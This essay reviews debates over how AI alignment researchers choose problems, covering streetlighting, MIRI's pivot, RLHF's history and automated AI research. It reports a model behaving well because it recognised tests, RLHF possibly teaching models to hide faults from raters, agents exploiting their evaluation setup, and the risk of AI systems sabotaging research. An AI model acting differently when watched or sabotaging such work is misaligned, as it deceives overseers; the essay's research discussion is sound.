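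The team's favourite example comes from the usual alignment tests Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, but it had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers were able to reduce this effect without understanding the whole network. They compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model was running. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

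Google DeepMind's team now chooses problems that it considers necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly yet. The team still allows exploration without a task in mind, but aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. This approach is close to a definition of tractable work, and the team accepts that it might miss breakthroughs. Team members disagree about how much undirected research to keep, and other researchers dispute whether the change was wise.

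The change cannot be a cohort effect, because the dates when these researchers entered the field stayed the same. Experience may have contributed, but a year or two is a short time for an age effect. The reasons they give point mainly to a period effect. They say that AI models had improved so quickly that researchers could test behaviour that had not existed a year earlier, and that AGI might arrive soon. The disappointing results from sparse autoencoders are better described as a field-stage effect, since they changed which problems looked promising to anyone who knew about them.

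Whether Nanda counts as a founder or a successor depends on where one takes the field to begin. He was a founder of mechanistic interpretability but came late to alignment research, which was about twenty years old by then. He could therefore be an example of a founder who turned to smaller problems or of a cautious successor.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI, the field's oldest organization, has changed direction more often. In 2017 it moved its main effort from agent foundations to new, engineering-heavy projects. At the end of 2020 its leader at the time, Nate Soares, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. The institute then spent two years looking for better plans and writing up its views.

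In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. It explained that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It had also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it had thought. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* confirmed the change, though the institute continued to support some technical research. Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed, arguing in a note to the strategy update that the institute had most to offer through research in the longer run.

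Most of these founders' effort went into a different kind of work, rather than into smaller questions within alignment research. Delbrück also left the field he had helped to start, but he thought he was leaving phage research to capable people, whereas MIRI's leaders thought the researchers they were leaving behind would probably fail. In either case, later arrivals make up a larger share of the field once the founders leave. McAleese's list records MIRI as closing as a technical organization in 2024 and opening as an advocacy group the same year. The Future of Humanity Institute, the second-oldest group on the list, also closed in 2024.

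MIRI and the DeepMind team drew different conclusions from some of the same events. Both were responding to rapid progress in AI and the possibility that little time remained, which affect researchers regardless of when they entered the field. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Commercial pressure also affects researchers of every generation. From around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since they might never get permission to release the results.

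Researchers who announce a change may not be typical. One longtime critic of interpretability thanked Nanda for the announcement and said that "most people pivot quietly". We also can't infer from either case what newcomers would have done in calmer times, because a newcomer in 2023 had no earlier agenda to give up.

### Data on when researchers entered

Nobody seems to have published data showing when individual alignment researchers entered the field and which problems each chose. Among the nearest sources, McAleese's list gives the founding dates of organizations, but a group founded in 2016 may have hired most of its staff in 2024. Conference data give the date of each paper but not when its authors entered the field.

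An analysis of MATS alumni comes closer, because it groups people by training cohort. It uses a 2025 survey and includes 4 to 20 people from each of nine cohorts. But it records jobs, funding and publications, not research topics, and successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights* reports that AI researchers with five years' experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. This finding concerns the attitudes of AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on alignment.

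The most promising source is a survey that asked about 125 alignment researchers how long they had worked in the field and which research directions they thought promising. As a group, they were most enthusiastic about interpretability and *evaluations* (tests of what models can and will do), and less enthusiastic about theory. About 60 per cent had been in the field for less than two years. The published results compare people by experience on little besides the ratio of men to women, but the anonymized answers are public, so anyone could check whether newer researchers favored interpretability more than experienced ones did.

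Even a clear difference might come from experience instead of date of entry, and the survey would miss the founders who had already left.

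## The dispute over whether alignment researchers choose easy problems

By the end of 2024, John Wentworth, who does theoretical alignment research, had given up hope that the field would settle on an approach to its central problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) opens with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers are *streetlighting*, the field's term for working on problems where progress is easy to see, whether or not those problems matter most for human survival.

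Wentworth took it as given that streetlighting happens and tried to explain why. He referred doubters to his own earlier posts and to an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI. He also granted that the main part of his explanation would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

This omission bothered several readers during LessWrong's annual review of older posts. In January 2026, *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* asked for more thorough and more critical assessments of the most popular posts of 2024. Thomas Kwa scored Wentworth's post at −4, in a review that *Voting results for the 2024 Review* lists as one of the most interesting. He thought that the linked posts did not explain Wentworth's view well enough, and that about 80 per cent of the post itself was a complaint that the average researcher's taste differs from that of someone who likes physics-style approaches.

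### Rewards for visible progress

Wentworth imagines two recent computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each enter a training programme or get a small grant. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check. For example, if a thief swaps a diamond for a picture that fools the security camera, the AI system guarding it may know that the diamond is gone when the people watching do not. Bob works on *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges, in the hope that judging the arguments is easier than answering the question.

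A few months later, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. The field keeps Bob and loses Alice, much as the invented career reviews described earlier removed risk-takers, except that Alice makes a sound decision to leave without anyone rejecting her.

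One commenter thought Wentworth was far too sure that Bob's work is worthless, because no theorem rules out debate as a solution and researchers sometimes abandon an approach at the first apparent obstacle. Kwa objected more generally that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is the correct choice, because researchers should consider their chance of success as well as a problem's importance. A problem that is twice as important is still a poor choice for someone who is ten times less likely to solve it. But if solving Bob's problem would contribute nothing to the safety of advanced AI, as Wentworth believes, then even a high chance of success would not make it worth choosing.

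Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth accepted this but objected that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao answered that the same had been true of research on making AI more capable. Many academics disliked GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models, and hardly anyone at first noticed OpenAI's *scaling laws*, which describe how models improve as developers make them larger.

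That history shows that a field can progress rapidly while most of its members admire the wrong work. But the people who believed in scaling could build a larger model and see whether it performed better. Alignment researchers can't run such a test on systems that don't exist yet, so it may take much longer to show that a neglected idea is good.

Funding was one of the few points on which the two sides nearly agreed. A doctoral student in physics asked whether to apply to MATS, the training programme, and worried about ending up on a problem chosen because it was easy. One person replied that this was likely, because participants soon have to apply for money to continue and need a project that will appeal to funders. A defender of the programme thought its mentors and critical colleagues were extremely valuable to a beginner. But he agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to write competitive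 applications so early, and wanted to give some of them one or two years of funding to explore. Hughes biologists, who were funded on similar terms, changed direction more often than their peers.

### Problems without footholds

Wentworth also saw individual newcomers drift towards easier problems, so he did not think selection explained everything. His third character, Carol, is studying Alice's problem when she notices how much damage tampering with the sensors can do. If the camera can be fooled, people can't tell when something has gone wrong, so they can't learn from their mistakes or reward the system for good behaviour. Carol wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without reliable sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns back to something easier.

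In Wentworth's account, Carol chooses an easier problem first and finds reasons for it afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and insist that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will deal with the hard part. Most often she doesn't think about the choice, because her friends treat her work as useful.

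His only evidence beyond personal experience is a workshop in which people tried to plan complete solutions to levels of the puzzle video game *Baba Is You* before making a move. He had heard that participants regularly invented simplifying assumptions like Carol's. This is suggestive, but the workshop was not a controlled experiment, and an afternoon with a puzzle game is very different from months spent choosing a research problem.

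One commenter asked whether researchers really behave like Carol, since the field gives people credit for pointing out new difficulties. Another was certain that they do, and recalled that five years earlier researchers had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard, that they needed to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something else. But unlike Carol, who turns away before making any decision, people who say this have seen the hard problem and decided against it for practical reasons. They are responding to rewards, and better funding might change their decision.

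A commenter who teaches problem-solving also described students going quiet at a point like Carol's, which he took as a sign that they had begun to think seriously. An observer who sees only a blank face could easily confuse this reaction with Carol's.

A hostile reviewer called the post "armchair psychologizing" about the supposed mental failings of Wentworth's opponents. The criticism is fair in Carol's case. Wentworth held that if someone argues her out of one excuse, she will have another, so nothing a researcher says in defence of an easier problem can count against his theory. The theory may still be true of many people, but nobody can test it by listening to their reasons.

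A more favourable reviewer found the description of Carol insightful and gave the post +4. The reviewer withheld a higher score because they disagreed with Wentworth's assumption that good researchers must keep the main problem in view. They thought people with well-developed taste could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity. Several later discoveries in molecular biology began this way, when somebody pursued an odd result in a minor project. However, those biologists had no deadline for reaching a particular answer, and many alignment researchers think their own field has one.

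### Convenient views and new recruits

Wentworth's next example is the head of an AI company who wants to be the first to build AGI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two prominent thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing to AGI. The other's views can, with some effort, be read as allowing a race. The company adopts the second thinker's views, which now have a large organization behind them even though neither thinker has changed his mind. The version that spreads among the staff is friendlier to racing than anything the second thinker believed.

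This is the least disputed part of the argument. Even Kwa agreed that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. It also doesn't depend on newcomers being timid, because a bold researcher who joined one of these companies would still find that the people who think alignment is easy have the money and computers.

Wentworth's argument about recruitment is much weaker. He blamed university clubs associated with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He believed that these clubs had been the main route into alignment research for several years, and that they mostly attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thought such students didn't know enough to see a way into the hardest problems, which takes roughly the skill of a physicist with a few years' research experience after a doctorate. He meant knowledge rather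 than qualifications, and has only a first degree himself. In the comments, he explained that researchers usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand, so it helps to know a lot of applied mathematics.

Figures from MATS contradict some of this. Only about a fifth of participants in its previous four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In its latest round, personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, followed by posts on the social network X, online courses, LessWrong and the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Student AI safety groups came sixth. Kwa also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants.

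The figures don't show where people first heard of the field, though. Someone who joined a club at nineteen might apply to MATS at twenty-four because a friend recommended it, and would then count as a professional who came through a personal recommendation. MATS is also so selective that its participants may know more than most newcomers.

Wentworth wanted the field to recruit physicists instead, and to let them form their own community. He based this on people he had met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, many of whom seemed to him to be making progress. The phage group, which included many physicists, is an encouraging precedent, but its members could test their ideas by counting viruses in a dish. One commenter suspected that physicists do well in physics largely because they can learn from experiments when they are wrong, an advantage they would lose in alignment theory. Another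 asked whether anyone had checked that physicists make progress on alignment, or whether they just spend longer on the hard problems without getting anywhere.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but uneasy that the conference was being drawn into what he called an "alignment culture war". He thinks mathematical work on alignment is neglected and may be crucial, but he called sweeping dismissals of everything else silly. He also feared they would antagonize people and make theory harder to promote.

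### Whether the original problems were better

Some critics thought Wentworth had the history backwards. In their view, the early theory was detached from reality, and the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real systems. Some of the early theory assumed that an AI system had unlimited computing power, or that a sharp boundary separated its reasoning from the world around it. Neither is true of a language model running in a data centre. Without experiments, theorists also had little evidence of whether their mathematics was leading to anything useful.

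A defender of the theorists replied that such assumptions are common throughout science. Machine learning, for instance, has a standard theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, but the theorem sets no limit on how large the network may have to be. The defender added that theorists had worked harder than anyone on what happens when a system is part of the world it reasons about. Both points are reasonable, but nobody could test how much the theorists' assumptions would matter for superintelligent AI. A physicist who ignores friction, by contrast, can roll a ball down a slope to find out how much it matters.

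Another critic argued that *perseveration*, by which he meant sticking with a problem or approach that is going nowhere, had probably done as much harm as streetlighting. The theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong about some of it. A researcher who refuses to give up may spend ten years on a problem that turns out not to matter. If so, the field should want people like Alice to leave some hard problems, though it can't tell in advance which ones.

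Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist MIRI once supported, shares Wentworth's wish for more work on agent foundations but gave a different reason for its decline. She argued that because MIRI had invented and promoted this research, many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless when MIRI announced that it had more or less failed. MIRI's extreme pessimism, in her view, also discouraged those who might have continued. If she is right, newcomers avoided the founders' questions partly because the founders had told them there was no point in trying, which is a simpler explanation than a lack of talent.

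### Legible and illegible problems

In 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, divided safety problems differently, into *legible* ones, which the leaders of AI companies and governments can understand, and *illegible* ones, which are obscure to them or fall into a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but they may well release one that has a problem they don't understand. One illegible problem is how to tell whether an AI system reasons well about philosophical questions, on which people disagree.

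Dai concluded that solving legible problems may do little good and could do harm. Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has fixed ten known problems, and there is an eleventh that its leaders don't understand. Researchers who fix the ten a year sooner also bring the release forward a year, which leaves a year less to solve the eleventh. They would do more good by working on the eleventh, or by explaining it so clearly that the leaders decide to wait.

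A problem's legibility is separate from its difficulty. A legible problem can be extremely difficult, and Dai would still advise leaving it to others, because companies have their own reasons to solve it. Arb Research's reviewers used "legible" differently, for problems that someone can already write a paper about, whether or not any leader understands them.

Wentworth agreed with much of this, but he was less concerned that progress on legible problems would make leaders overconfident than that it often makes illegible problems worse. His main example was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. RLHF makes models more helpful and polite, but it may also teach them to hide faults that raters would notice, so that the remaining faults are ones nobody can see.

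Dai's argument depends on companies holding a system back until they have fixed the problems they understand. But companies have released many models that they knew would sometimes invent facts. If a company will release a system on a fixed date, work on legible problems makes the system safer without shortening the time before release. The argument is stronger for dangers so serious that a company would delay release until it had fixed them.

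### Early researchers and "pragmatic alignment"

Wentworth attributed streetlighting mostly to what happens to newcomers. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) instead blames some of the field's earliest and most influential members. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers at the leading companies did a great deal to speed up AI, until there was little meaningful difference between making AI safer and making it more capable.

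Ngo traces this to a habit of reasoning he calls *pragmatic alignment*, in which researchers justified a project by predicting that it would help safety more than capabilities. Such predictions are easy to skew, because anyone can imagine a future in which their favourite project helps. The community was also very reluctant to accuse powerful people of fooling themselves. Ngo includes himself in this, having found that he once voted strongly against a post critical of AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

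Ngo's main example is RLHF. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike saw it as a step towards *scalable oversight*, ways for people to supervise systems whose work they can't check directly. According to Ngo, researchers rarely took the next step, but RLHF helped turn language models into products. OpenAI combined it with lessons from an earlier project on web browsing to make ChatGPT, which drew billions of dollars into AI. By then Irving had moved to DeepMind, where he persuaded colleagues to take large language models seriously. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant as a way to study alignment, although no such assistant existed yet.

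Researchers also disagree about how much RLHF mattered. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo cites OpenAI's report that its raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out to him that this comparison probably makes RLHF look better than it is, because the smaller model had been trained to please the raters.

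Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster progress in AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. His account of motives calls for the same caution, because a project can have unwelcome results even if the people who began it reasoned honestly, and it is hard to establish from an essay written years later who reasoned honestly.

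The essay matters here because it criticizes people who entered the field early. Christiano was doing significant alignment research by 2013, when the field had almost no jobs. Amodei, whom Ngo also criticizes, was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Newcomers who trained with these researchers learned to work on the same kinds of problem.

A commenter on the essay described how this can go wrong. Redwood Research had promoted control, which aims to limit the harm a hostile model could do, for reasons that depended on its own view of the situation. Junior researchers took up the subject without fully understanding those reasons. Short grants and training programmes pushed them to start experiments by about the third day, when they might have done better to read for six weeks first. The commenter suspected that their mentors would have welcomed the extra reading, and that the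 juniors were afraid to ask.

Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems, thought that Ngo underestimated how much researchers lose by holding back. At a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. It decided not to publish these ideas and kept working on theory. Nobody gives a group credit for steps it doesn't take, Kulveit wrote, and for the next few years his group had trouble keeping people and finding money. So selection can work against people who hold back out of caution about AI, as well as people like Alice who choose hard problems.

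Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, disagreed more deeply. He accused Ngo of "glamorizing illegibility", meaning admiring work because its value is hard to demonstrate. Marks thinks researchers are bad at recognizing progress by argument alone, and that practical uses help separate real insights from fashionable ones. He also defended the decision to study RLHF before debate. If a team tries debate first and the model improves, it can't tell whether debate helped or human ratings alone would have done as well. The need for this baseline is a good reason to do some tractable work.

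Marks conceded that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he was not convinced that they had. He wrote that current models mostly don't cause havoc and that they write out much of their thinking in words people can read. Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. He also doubted that anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. If he is right, nobody can show whether the early researchers did more harm than good.

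Dai doubted that the field's first years deserve much nostalgia. He said that the supposedly clear-sighted early community had a plan for a small team at MIRI to build a safe superintelligence by itself. A reply in *What just happened?* suggests that he probably overstated how much this was MIRI's strategy. But if it was even partly the plan, the founders' boldness extended to projects that few people would now recommend.

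### The quarrel over "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers often call their field *pre-paradigmatic*, meaning that it does not yet have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Wentworth had hoped that it would soon find one and then advance much faster. He had advised researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field to spend a lot of effort explaining their assumptions and methods, because colleagues don't share them and a paradigm can grow only as such ideas spread. By 2024 he thought that something like a paradigm was forming, but around the wrong problems.

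One critic replied that this misreads Kuhn. Paradigms win, in Kuhn's words, by being "more successful than their competitors in solving a few problems" that researchers already consider urgent, not because people explain their views to one another until they settle on an average. The critic therefore advised alignment researchers to find out which problems rival camps consider important and to solve one with their own methods. He named five such camps, including Soares's at MIRI and that of David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks.

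Kuhn's history of electricity supports the critic, since Franklin's theory won largely by explaining the Leyden jar. But the critic describes how a field acquires a paradigm, whereas Wentworth's advice describes fairly well how people work before it has one. It is also doubtful whether alignment has a comparable problem, because the rival camps disagree about which problems are hard, and some would not be impressed by a solution that works only on present models.

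A more awkward problem for Wentworth is that a paradigm in Kuhn's sense directs people to puzzles they expect to solve, so a field that found one would probably do more of what he calls streetlighting. He could answer that working on such puzzles is useful only where a theory is exact enough for a small failure to expose a large mistake, and that alignment researchers have no such theory.

### Disagreements about facts and about difficulty

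Some of these disputes are about facts that someone could look up or measure, such as where new researchers come from, what they knew when they arrived, whether those who give up a hard problem leave the field, and whether physicists do better than others. How far RLHF sped up the growth of the AI industry is also a factual question, but a much harder one. Most of the evidence so far is personal impressions, and the MATS figures are a rare exception.

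The dispute over whether Bob is wasting his time is different, because it depends on whether methods developed on present systems will still work on much more capable ones. Wentworth's test is whether a piece of work will still be useful once someone has solved the rest of the problem, since the solution may change a great deal about how AI systems work. He thinks most attempts to align systems built by current methods fail this test. Gao compared this view to that of the language researchers who insisted for years that neural networks had learned only the surface of language and that no amount of scaling would lead to real understanding. Their position became harder and harder to defend. The comparison shows that experts can be wrong about which work will generalize, but it can't show that Wentworth is wrong.

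Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He thinks most of the work in it is poor, but that it rewards the right things, and that the field might well be on track to deal with the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expects. Interpretability is also the largest topic in both counts of conference papers described earlier. His complaint about this large part of the field is therefore mostly that it will be too slow. Someone who expected advanced AI much later could share his view of the research and be fairly content with it.

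Another commenter who largely sided with Wentworth similarly believed that the field would eventually solve the real problems by working on one tractable piece after another, as other young sciences have done. But he thought that alignment faces a tight deadline and requires ideas about minds that nobody has had yet.

The deadline can equally support the opposite conclusion. Another commenter argued that if advanced AI is less than about five years away, researchers should work within current methods, because companies will not adopt an entirely new approach in time. A physicist who spent three years developing a deep theory of agency might then be right and still have no effect on the systems that companies build. The two commenters could give Alice opposite advice even if they agreed about every newcomer's background and motives and about how soon advanced AI will arrive, because they differ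 over whether improvements to current methods could be enough.

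## What each mechanism predicts for alignment research

Nobody can yet tell Alice whether improvements to current methods will be enough. It should be easier to find out why so many newcomers end up working on problems like Bob's. If short grants are the reason, funders can lengthen them. Longer grants will change little if the reason is that the field has few large questions anyone knows how to start on.

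The table lists what we should expect to see in alignment research if each mechanism were the main one at work.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Evidence against it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group formation | People work on their organization's kind of problem and change when they move to another | Independent researchers choose the same problems as employees | Fund small, separate groups instead of enlarging the big ones |
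| Training | Graduates of fellowships choose smaller problems than other people who entered in the same year, even after getting secure posts | The difference disappears once they have secure posts | Teach unsolved problems, allow time to read before the first experiment, recruit from other fields |
| Rewards | The same person takes on harder problems when funding lasts longer | People with secure posts choose much as people on short grants do | Longer grants that don't specify results |
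| Selection | Newcomers start on hard problems as often as founders did, but those who do so leave sooner | People who leave had the same mix of problems as people who stay | Fewer reviews, and rules that allow a failure or two |
| Field age | Founders who stay move to smaller problems along with everyone else | Founders keep asking large questions while newcomers in the same years do not | New tools and new problems, since changes to grants or hiring will do little |
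| Mentorship | Newcomers' problems follow their mentors' problems | Fellows with very different mentors work on the same things two years later | Choose mentors for variety and give those with rare interests more places |

A lottery for long grants would test several of these predictions at once. Suppose a funder has 200 good applicants, half working on hard problems and half on tractable ones. It picks 100 by lot for three years of support and gives the rest the usual few months, after which they must reapply. If selection is the main mechanism, long grants should keep many more people on hard problems, but few people with tractable problems should change topic. If rewards matter most, some of them should switch to hard problems. If the age of the field matters most, long grants should make little difference to either group.

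The effects of training could be mistaken for selection in this test, because people who have lost the habit of looking for large questions might stay with tractable ones even on a long grant. The funder would therefore have to compare applicants who had completed a fellowship with applicants who had not. Someone would also have to decide which problems are hard. The rival camps in alignment disagree about that, so each could rate the projects separately, without knowing who had won a long grant.

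MATS could test mentorship more easily. When two very different mentors both want the same applicant, the programme could assign the applicant to one of them at random and check two years later what the applicant works on. Random assignment would answer the usual objection that students choose advisers they already resemble. Such cases are probably rare, so the test would need several rounds of fellows.

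So far the evidence consists mostly of single cases, such as the changes of course at Google DeepMind and MIRI.

### Where older sciences are a poor guide

Anyone with a suitable laboratory could grow Delbrück's seven phages, but researchers who want to study the most capable AI models usually need the cooperation of the companies that build them, and many work for those companies. Even invited outsiders face limits. METR, which evaluates AI systems, disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

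This weakens two comparisons with older fields. In biomedicine, outsiders with their own laboratories renewed subfields after a leading scientist died, but outsiders in alignment may not be able to get the models they need. The comparison with tenure is also weaker, because a tenured professor can usually choose a problem, while a company can reassign a well-paid researcher or refuse to publish the result. If company researchers stick to tractable problems, that doesn't show that job security makes no difference.

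Alignment researchers may also never run out of problems, however many they solve. Biologists could discover the structure of DNA only once, but each generation of AI models raises new problems, such as how to test a model that recognizes tests. However, a solution for one generation may not work on the next, so results may not accumulate as they do in Kuhn's normal science. New models also make it harder to separate a field-stage effect from a period effect, because the problems available in alignment depend largely on what AI companies released that year, whereas in molecular biology they depended mostly on what biologists had already solved.

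The most important difference may be the deadline. Kuhn could defend narrow work partly because a mature science has time to find its mistakes, and alignment researchers may have much less time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, especially since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear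 answers.

Which remedies are worth trying depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. The Howard Hughes biologists pulled ahead of their peers only four or five years after their appointments. Alignment experiments are usually quicker than biological ones, so longer grants might produce results sooner. But if advanced AI is only two years away, longer grants could come too late even if short grants are the whole problem, and persuading established researchers to change topics would be faster. If it is twenty years away, better training and more varied mentors might do more good, because their effects would spread through several generations of students.

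### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth's proposal to recruit physicists addresses the effects of training, since people from another field have not learned alignment's usual puzzles. The example of the phage group, which included many physicists, seems to support the proposal.

But its record doesn't show that physics was what mattered. Luria and Hershey, who started the group with Delbrück, were not physicists. Crick, who trained in physics, and Watson, who trained in zoology, worked out the structure of DNA together. The strictly trained biochemists in Kornberg's department also did a great deal to make genetic engineering possible.

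The physicists who moved into phage research had a summer course to prepare them and, unlike alignment theorists, could quickly test their ideas by experiment. They were also largely self-selected, because the field had few jobs. A funder who advertised well-paid posts in alignment would attract physicists with more varied motives. There is also no record of how many physicists tried biology and achieved nothing.

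The record better supports a broader policy of recruiting people from several fields who already care about a large question, then giving them a short course and some way to test their ideas. MATS's reported scoring formula does the opposite on the empirical track by marking down applicants with distant experience. A funder could test whether physicists in particular do better by offering the same grants to mathematicians and economists with as much research experience.

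### Research that people can evaluate

All these remedies assume that people do the research, but AI systems already do some of it. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge the results. Anthropic had gone further in June of that year, The Decoder reported, saying that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If that is right, AI systems are taking over much of what Kuhn called normal science.

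In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how automating alignment research could fail. He argued that work is easier to automate when people can evaluate it, because developers can train AI systems on the evaluations and notice when something goes wrong. He therefore sorted research by how people evaluate it.

What Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, where everyone wants to improve a single score, such as how accurately a model predicts text, is the easiest to judge. "Normal science", his term for ordinary experimental research, is harder to judge because people have to decide whether an experiment was useful and what its results mean. Still, scientists have usually reached agreement through experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only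 think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

Much alignment research is empirical. Someone who thinks a model behaves well only because it recognizes tests can suppress that recognition and see whether it still behaves well. Conceptual alignment research includes clarifying what agency is, working out which dangers to expect, and deciding whether the overall case for a system's safety is sound.

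The distinction depends on what evidence is available, not on how ambitious the work is. Carlsmith does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, because it made predictions that others could test. A question can change category. Early work on AI debate was conceptual because nobody could yet try the method properly, but researchers can now run experiments on it. Agent foundations is partly in both categories. A mathematician can check a proof about an idealized agent, but the proof doesn't establish whether the definition of that agent captures what matters in a real system.

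Carlsmith expected that people would need more conceptual research to build superintelligence safely. But he was cautiously optimistic that they could first build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, mainly through empirical work. Automated empirical research could also make conceptual research easier to automate. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, interpretability and other ways of checking an AI system's reasoning, which would help people judge when to trust its answers to questions they can't test. The plan could fail if AI systems with hidden aims sabotaged the research, or if good automated researchers arrived too late to do enough of it.

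Even empirical research may be hard to evaluate before anyone has done it. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals for empirical projects. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed about which of two was better only about 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues then let them discuss their disagreements, and kept only comparisons where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed widely. On these 92 comparisons, the researchers agreed about 77 per cent of the time, and the best AI model matched their preferences 60 per cent of the time. Researchers may therefore be poor at predicting which project will produce a sound result, even if they are good at recognizing one.

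### AI systems as researchers

AI systems do best when people have already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

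share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ideal − teacher)

Here "ideal" is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ideal is 80 and the student reaches 75, the method has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, or 0.75. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

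Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. When its researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model in commercial use, they found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had exploited features of the particular models and data they were given. They also needed people to point them in different directions, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

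In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on ten known failures, such as deception and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for each. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Still, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Most of the agents' methods came from the existing literature, and Anthropic reports that 98 per cent of their proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark.

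*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill in choosing experiments separately from skill in programming. Each model described the experiments to run, and the same coding agent always ran them. The study compared each model with the best human expert on each of eight AI research tasks. The experts used 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach their level, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months.

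People had already chosen the problems, however, and the models could get a quick, reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, the ratio fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. They also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required one.

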